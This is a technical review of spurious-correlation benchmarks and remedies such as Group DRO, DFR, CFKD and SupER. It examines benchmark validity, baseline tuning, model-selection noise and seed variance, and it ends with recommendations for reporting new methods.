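In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined 22 methods on eight benchmarks. They began with published results from SubpopBench, a 2023 library for testing such methods under the same conditions. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++. Across methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. The scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points on both Waterbirds and NICO++, so the methods had not all reached the same ceiling.

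Bell and colleagues then trained the networks again with SubpopBench's procedure. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images, and used it to train with three seeds. This time the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which trains on blends of images from different groups. They also built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with the same group sizes but urban and rural backgrounds. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for four methods.

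| Method | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| Reweighting | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| Resampling | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Group DRO | 84.8 | 89.5 |

Chance could easily explain why the order changed even between two datasets that differ only in their scenery. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, it has 642 test images, and an accuracy of 87 per cent has a standard error of 1.3 points. Averaging over three seeds does not remove this error, because every network is tested on the same images.

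### Testing the benchmarks

Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a benchmark that claims to measure how well a method handles shortcuts:

- Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones. This is called convergent validity.

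Convergent validity requires a measure of similarity, so they introduced a statistic, K, for how much harder a shortcut makes the task:

K = log (P_reweighted / P_standard)

P_standard is the probability that a network with standard training gives to the correct labels of the worst test group, and P_reweighted is the same probability for a network trained with equal weight on each group. Suppose the group is a single waterbird on land. If the reweighted network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the standard network gives it 0.2, K is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.4. A K near zero means that discouraging the shortcut makes little difference.

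K depends on how often the shortcut matches the label, how easily the network can detect the shortcut, and how hard the real task is. Mutual information, a common alternative, measures only how often the shortcut and label match. When Bell and colleagues hid the Waterbirds backgrounds under random noise, K fell, and when they put the noise on the birds, it rose. Mutual information did not change either time. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO in the formula gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97.

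In the next table, the spread between groups is the standard deviation of group accuracies under standard training, and the spread between methods is the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracies. The last column shows how much the correlation with other benchmarks falls per unit difference in K, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
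|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
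| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs for studying backgrounds, failed all three tests. SubpopBench has no background labels for these photographs, so the groups are the same as the classes, and the test could not have shown a failure on mismatched backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants failed on convergent validity, which was reassuring because Bell and colleagues had built it as a check, with a shortcut (whether the photograph came from Asia or Europe) that networks could hardly detect.

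MultiNLI also failed on convergent validity, but the evidence against it is weaker. Its K was computed with the language model BERT and the image benchmarks' K with ResNet-50, and Bell and colleagues say that K is not comparable between the two models. The only other language benchmark was CivilComments, and a single comparison cannot give a slope, so the result must depend on comparisons with image datasets. Waterbirds may score high partly because it was compared with Citybirds, which is nearly the same dataset.

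NICO++ passed, although it had the lowest K, −0.47. Reweighting made the correct labels in its worst group less probable, so NICO++ is probably difficult for some reason other than a shortcut. That would explain why a remedy that works well on Waterbirds can do badly on NICO++.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best on it. This raised worst-group accuracy by only about 0.35 points on average over eight datasets, compared with always using Group DRO, which had the best average across all benchmarks. On MetaShift it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. They also found that a few simple methods, including reweighting, resampling and Group DRO, all of which use group labels, did consistently well across benchmarks, which may be the more useful result.

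### Tuned standard training as a baseline

A remedy can look better than it is if the baseline is poorly tuned. Two earlier comparisons cited by Bell and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) and Joshi and colleagues (2023), found that standard training can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning. SubpopBench's results suggest that this depends on the dataset. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent as Park and colleagues list it. PDE starts with a small part of the training data and gradually adds more, and ElRep penalises the size of the network's final features.

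| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 82.6 ± 0.4 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
| LISA | 88.7 ± 0.6 | 86.3 ± 1.2 | 84.1 ± 0.4 |
| PDE | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 0.1 |
| ElRep | 88.8 ± 0.7 | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 72.1 ± 2.5 |

On MetaShift, standard training came within 3 points of Group DRO, but on CelebA it was 26 points behind. PDE and ElRep beat standard training by about 20 points on Waterbirds and nearly 30 on CelebA, but scored below it on MetaShift. The Waterbirds and CelebA scores for PDE and ElRep come from the teams that developed the two methods or from later work on such methods, while Park and colleagues ran the MetaShift tests. The drop may therefore come from the dataset, from less careful tuning by a different team, or both.

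Teams can get quite different results with the same method. Bell and colleagues followed SubpopBench's procedure, but their accuracy for Group DRO was 6 points higher than the published figure on Waterbirds and almost 10 points lower on MetaShift, where the published spreads were only 1.0 and 0.4 points respectively. For standard training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0 per cent and Kirichenko and colleagues 73.8 per cent. A new method that scored 74 per cent would seem to gain 14 points over the lower baseline but only 0.2 over the higher one.

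### A comparison with very few exceptions

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five remedies with scarce data and strong shortcuts, conditions they consider typical of medical applications. They used the same five tasks as the 2025 CFKD paper and made two versions of four of them. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98 per cent of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it matched the label in 98 per cent of images in one class and half of those in the other. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so every rare group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation. The fifth task, the follicle dataset of 1,507 images, kept its natural proportions.

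For each dataset, one ResNet-18 was trained from random weights, and every remedy was applied to that network. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent. Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC used the true group labels.

| Task | Standard | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 4.8 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
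| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | 23.0 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
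| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender ranked the methods by the average of the four group accuracies, and CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. On the asymmetric smiling task, CFKD raised the average from 59.4 to 86.6 per cent, while RR-ClArC reached 80.5. By worst-group accuracy, CFKD came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD left the average unchanged at 75.4 per cent and lowered worst-group accuracy, while DFR had the best average, at 81.8.

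Bender is also an author of CFKD, so this is not an independent test of the method, and it may not be a full repetition either. For the symmetric tasks and the follicles, the average accuracies for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC match those in the 2025 CFKD paper to the decimal place, which suggests that both papers report the same runs. If so, the asymmetric versions are the only new evidence for CFKD. The results for DFR differ between the papers. Its average accuracy on symmetric Camelyon17 fell from 71.9 per cent in 2025 to 63.2 per cent in 2026, while its average on the follicles rose from 73.3 to 82.7 per cent.

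The comparison also favoured CFKD in several ways. As in most of the 2025 tests, CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data. DFR normally refits the last layer on new images, but here it had to reuse training images, and in most tasks it had only 8 per group. The network usually classified all of these correctly, so the refitting had almost no errors to learn from. DFR had the second-best average on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network classified 81.6 per cent of them correctly. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that already relied on the shortcut.

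Group labels are often unavailable, so Delzer and Bender also tried to infer them with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). This method maps which parts of each image influenced the network's answer, then groups images with similar maps. SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On the hair-colour task, it tended to group people by background colour instead of gender.

On the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC's average accuracy rose from 79.6 to 86.8 per cent with inferred labels, even though these were almost identical to the true ones. A 7-point difference from such a small change suggests that many of the smaller differences between methods are unreliable. Some of those differences also depend on very few images. RR-ClArC's lead over CFKD on the symmetric hair-colour task amounts to six of the rare group's 165 test images.

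### Choosing the final network

A network's measured accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. If its true accuracy on the group is 60 per cent, it has a 36 per cent chance of getting both images right and a 16 per cent chance of getting both wrong. The uncorrected network for symmetric Camelyon17 had an average group accuracy of 75.0 per cent on validation images but only 55.3 per cent on test images. Delzer and Bender used validation scores like these to choose training lengths and settings for most of the methods, and they acknowledge that this made the choice unreliable.

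Waterbirds has a better validation set, with 133 images in each of its smallest groups, but the sampling error is still large. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.2 points at 60 per cent accuracy and 133 images. If errors of this size were independent, a setting that is truly 3 points better than another would still score lower about three times in ten. If 16 settings all had a true accuracy of 60 per cent, the highest score would be about 67 per cent. The real errors are correlated because all the networks are evaluated on the same images, so these figures somewhat overstate the problem. A separate test set keeps the inflated validation score from being reported as the final result, but it cannot correct a poor choice of setting.

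Many methods that need no group labels for training still use them to choose the final network. Just Train Twice, Project-Probe-Aggregate and SupER all do this. SupER, introduced in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses CLIP to find the parts of an image that match a general word such as "bird", separates the features related to those parts from the rest, and classifies the image with the related ones. Liu and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. They explain that SupER does not need this rule and that they used it for a fair comparison with earlier work.

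The rule for choosing a network matters most when the training data has no exceptions to the shortcut. In the version of Waterbirds where every training background matches its bird, the validation set still contains 599 birds on mismatched backgrounds. Choosing a network by its accuracy on these birds relies on information that the training data lacks, namely which feature is the shortcut. For MetaShift, Liu and colleagues took the validation images from the test conditions, but these included only 34 cats and 47 dogs. An accuracy of 75 per cent on the 34 cats has a standard error of 7.4 points.

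A fair report would give results with and without group labels for model selection. Puli and colleagues did this for their penalty on the squared score, and its gain over standard training on Waterbirds was almost the same in both cases.

### Variation between seeds

Variation between seeds depends on the data. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 64.9 ± 1.5 per cent when 95 per cent of training backgrounds matched the bird, and 46.4 ± 6.9 per cent when all of them did. One plausible reason is that when every background matches, the training data don't determine how much weight the network should give to the bird, so chance has more influence.

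A spread of 6.9 points makes small gains hard to detect. If two methods varied this much and had three runs each, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 5.6 points. An apparent gain of 5 points could then easily be due to chance.

The figure after ± can be a standard deviation, which describes how much single runs vary, or a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of their average. Vashisht and colleagues refer to theirs as standard deviations. For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

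√((s₁² + s₂²)/n).

Each Waterbirds experiment was run ten times. When every training background matched the bird type, noisy-label pretraining raised out-group accuracy from 38.5 ± 0.88 to 44.1 ± 1.60 per cent. The standard error of the difference is √((0.88² + 1.60²)/10), or 0.58 points, so the gain of 5.6 points is about ten standard errors, and different seeds would be very unlikely to reverse it.

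The evidence is much weaker for the runs in which 95 per cent of backgrounds matched and both methods used label smoothing with a coefficient of 0.1. Out-group accuracy rose from 49.44 ± 3.80 to 51.46 ± 1.48 per cent with pretraining. This gain of 2.0 points is about 1.6 times its standard error of 1.3 points. If pretraining had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in seven. With the same spreads, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points would take about 32 runs of each method.

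In-group accuracy fell by 7.1 points in the first comparison and by 5.1 in the second, each about 20 standard errors. With label smoothing and a 95 per cent match, noisy-label pretraining therefore clearly hurt accuracy on matched birds, but it is unclear whether it helped on mismatched ones.

### Why a consistent gain can fail on another dataset

Repeating an experiment with new seeds shows how the result varies with the initial weights, the data order and, in noisy-label pretraining, the choice of labels to flip. It leaves the images, the shortcut and the type of network unchanged. The measured gain on a dataset can be written as

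g + d + e

where g is the method's average gain over all the datasets of interest, d is how far this dataset departs from that average, and e is the error from using a limited number of runs. A hundred times as many runs would make e about ten times smaller, but would not change d. Only more datasets can show how much d varies.

Vashisht and colleagues' results show how large d can be. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after noisy-label pretraining. For the slab data and the dominoes with clothing, accuracy is measured with the easy feature shuffled.

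| Test | Runs | Change | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slab data | 10 | +13.9 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| Waterbirds, 100% match, out-group | 10 | +5.6 | 0.58 | 9.7 |
| Clothing, 3 layers, 100% match | 3 | +1.1 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| Clothing, 3 layers, 95% match | 3 | −11.9 | 0.62 | −19 |

The drop on the last dominoes dataset is as well established as the gain on Waterbirds, even allowing for the small number of runs. Neither result is due to chance variation between seeds, and the result on one dataset does not predict the result on the other.

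Sometimes such a reversal clearly happens because the method depends on something the new dataset lacks. Spawrious, for example, is a collection of pictures of four dog breeds in different scenery. In three of its six versions, every combination of breed and scenery in the training set has 3,168 images. Reweighting by group size then gives every image the same weight, and in Liu and colleagues' results it scores exactly the same as standard training on these versions. On the easiest of the other three versions, where some groups are much smaller, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 78.4 to 87.4 per cent.

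Waterbirds shows the same dependence on exceptions. The next table gives Liu and colleagues' worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Method | 95% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 46.4 ± 6.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4 ± 1.0 | 61.3 ± 5.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.4 |
| DFR | 89.7 ± 2.4 | 48.2 ± 0.4 |
| SupER | 84.4 ± 2.3 | 79.7 ± 1.7 |

DFR went from the best of these methods to almost no better than standard training, probably because of which images were used to refit the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained only on birds against matching backgrounds still learned good features for the birds, so refitting on balanced validation images should have helped. Refitting on the training images could not have helped, because none of them showed a bird against a mismatched background.

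SupER held up much better because it gets its information about the bird from CLIP and a written prompt rather than from exceptions. But on Spawrious, replacing the prompt word "dog" with "animal" lowered its worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on average. Liu and colleagues also tuned the strength of CLIP's guidance separately for each dataset, with values from 1 to 80.

Methods may also overfit to a benchmark that researchers have used for years. Liu and colleagues trained and tested a network on Waterbirds with the backgrounds removed and got a worst-group accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Several remedies scored higher with the backgrounds present, which Liu and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting. But 85.6 per cent is probably too low a baseline to show this, since Kirichenko and colleagues reached 95.5 per cent in a similar test with birds on grey. Liu and colleagues also used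 standard training on far more landbirds than waterbirds, whereas Group DRO and reweighting correct for that imbalance as well as for the background.

### What a convincing report should contain

At a minimum, a report of a new remedy should include:

- results on at least three datasets with different kinds of shortcut, including one where exceptions are absent or very rare and one where the shortcut is not the main difficulty;
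- accuracy for every group before and after the remedy, with the number of test images in each group;
- a standard-training baseline with the same network, total training steps and number of settings tried, as well as a simple method such as reweighting if group labels are available;
- the exact procedure for each competing method, including which images it used and any departure from the original version;
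- the rule for choosing the final network, the number of validation images in the smallest group, and results from a rule that uses no group labels;
- at least ten runs per method, or more if the spread is large, with the difference from the baseline and its standard error;
- a test by people who did not develop the method, with settings fixed before they see the test results.
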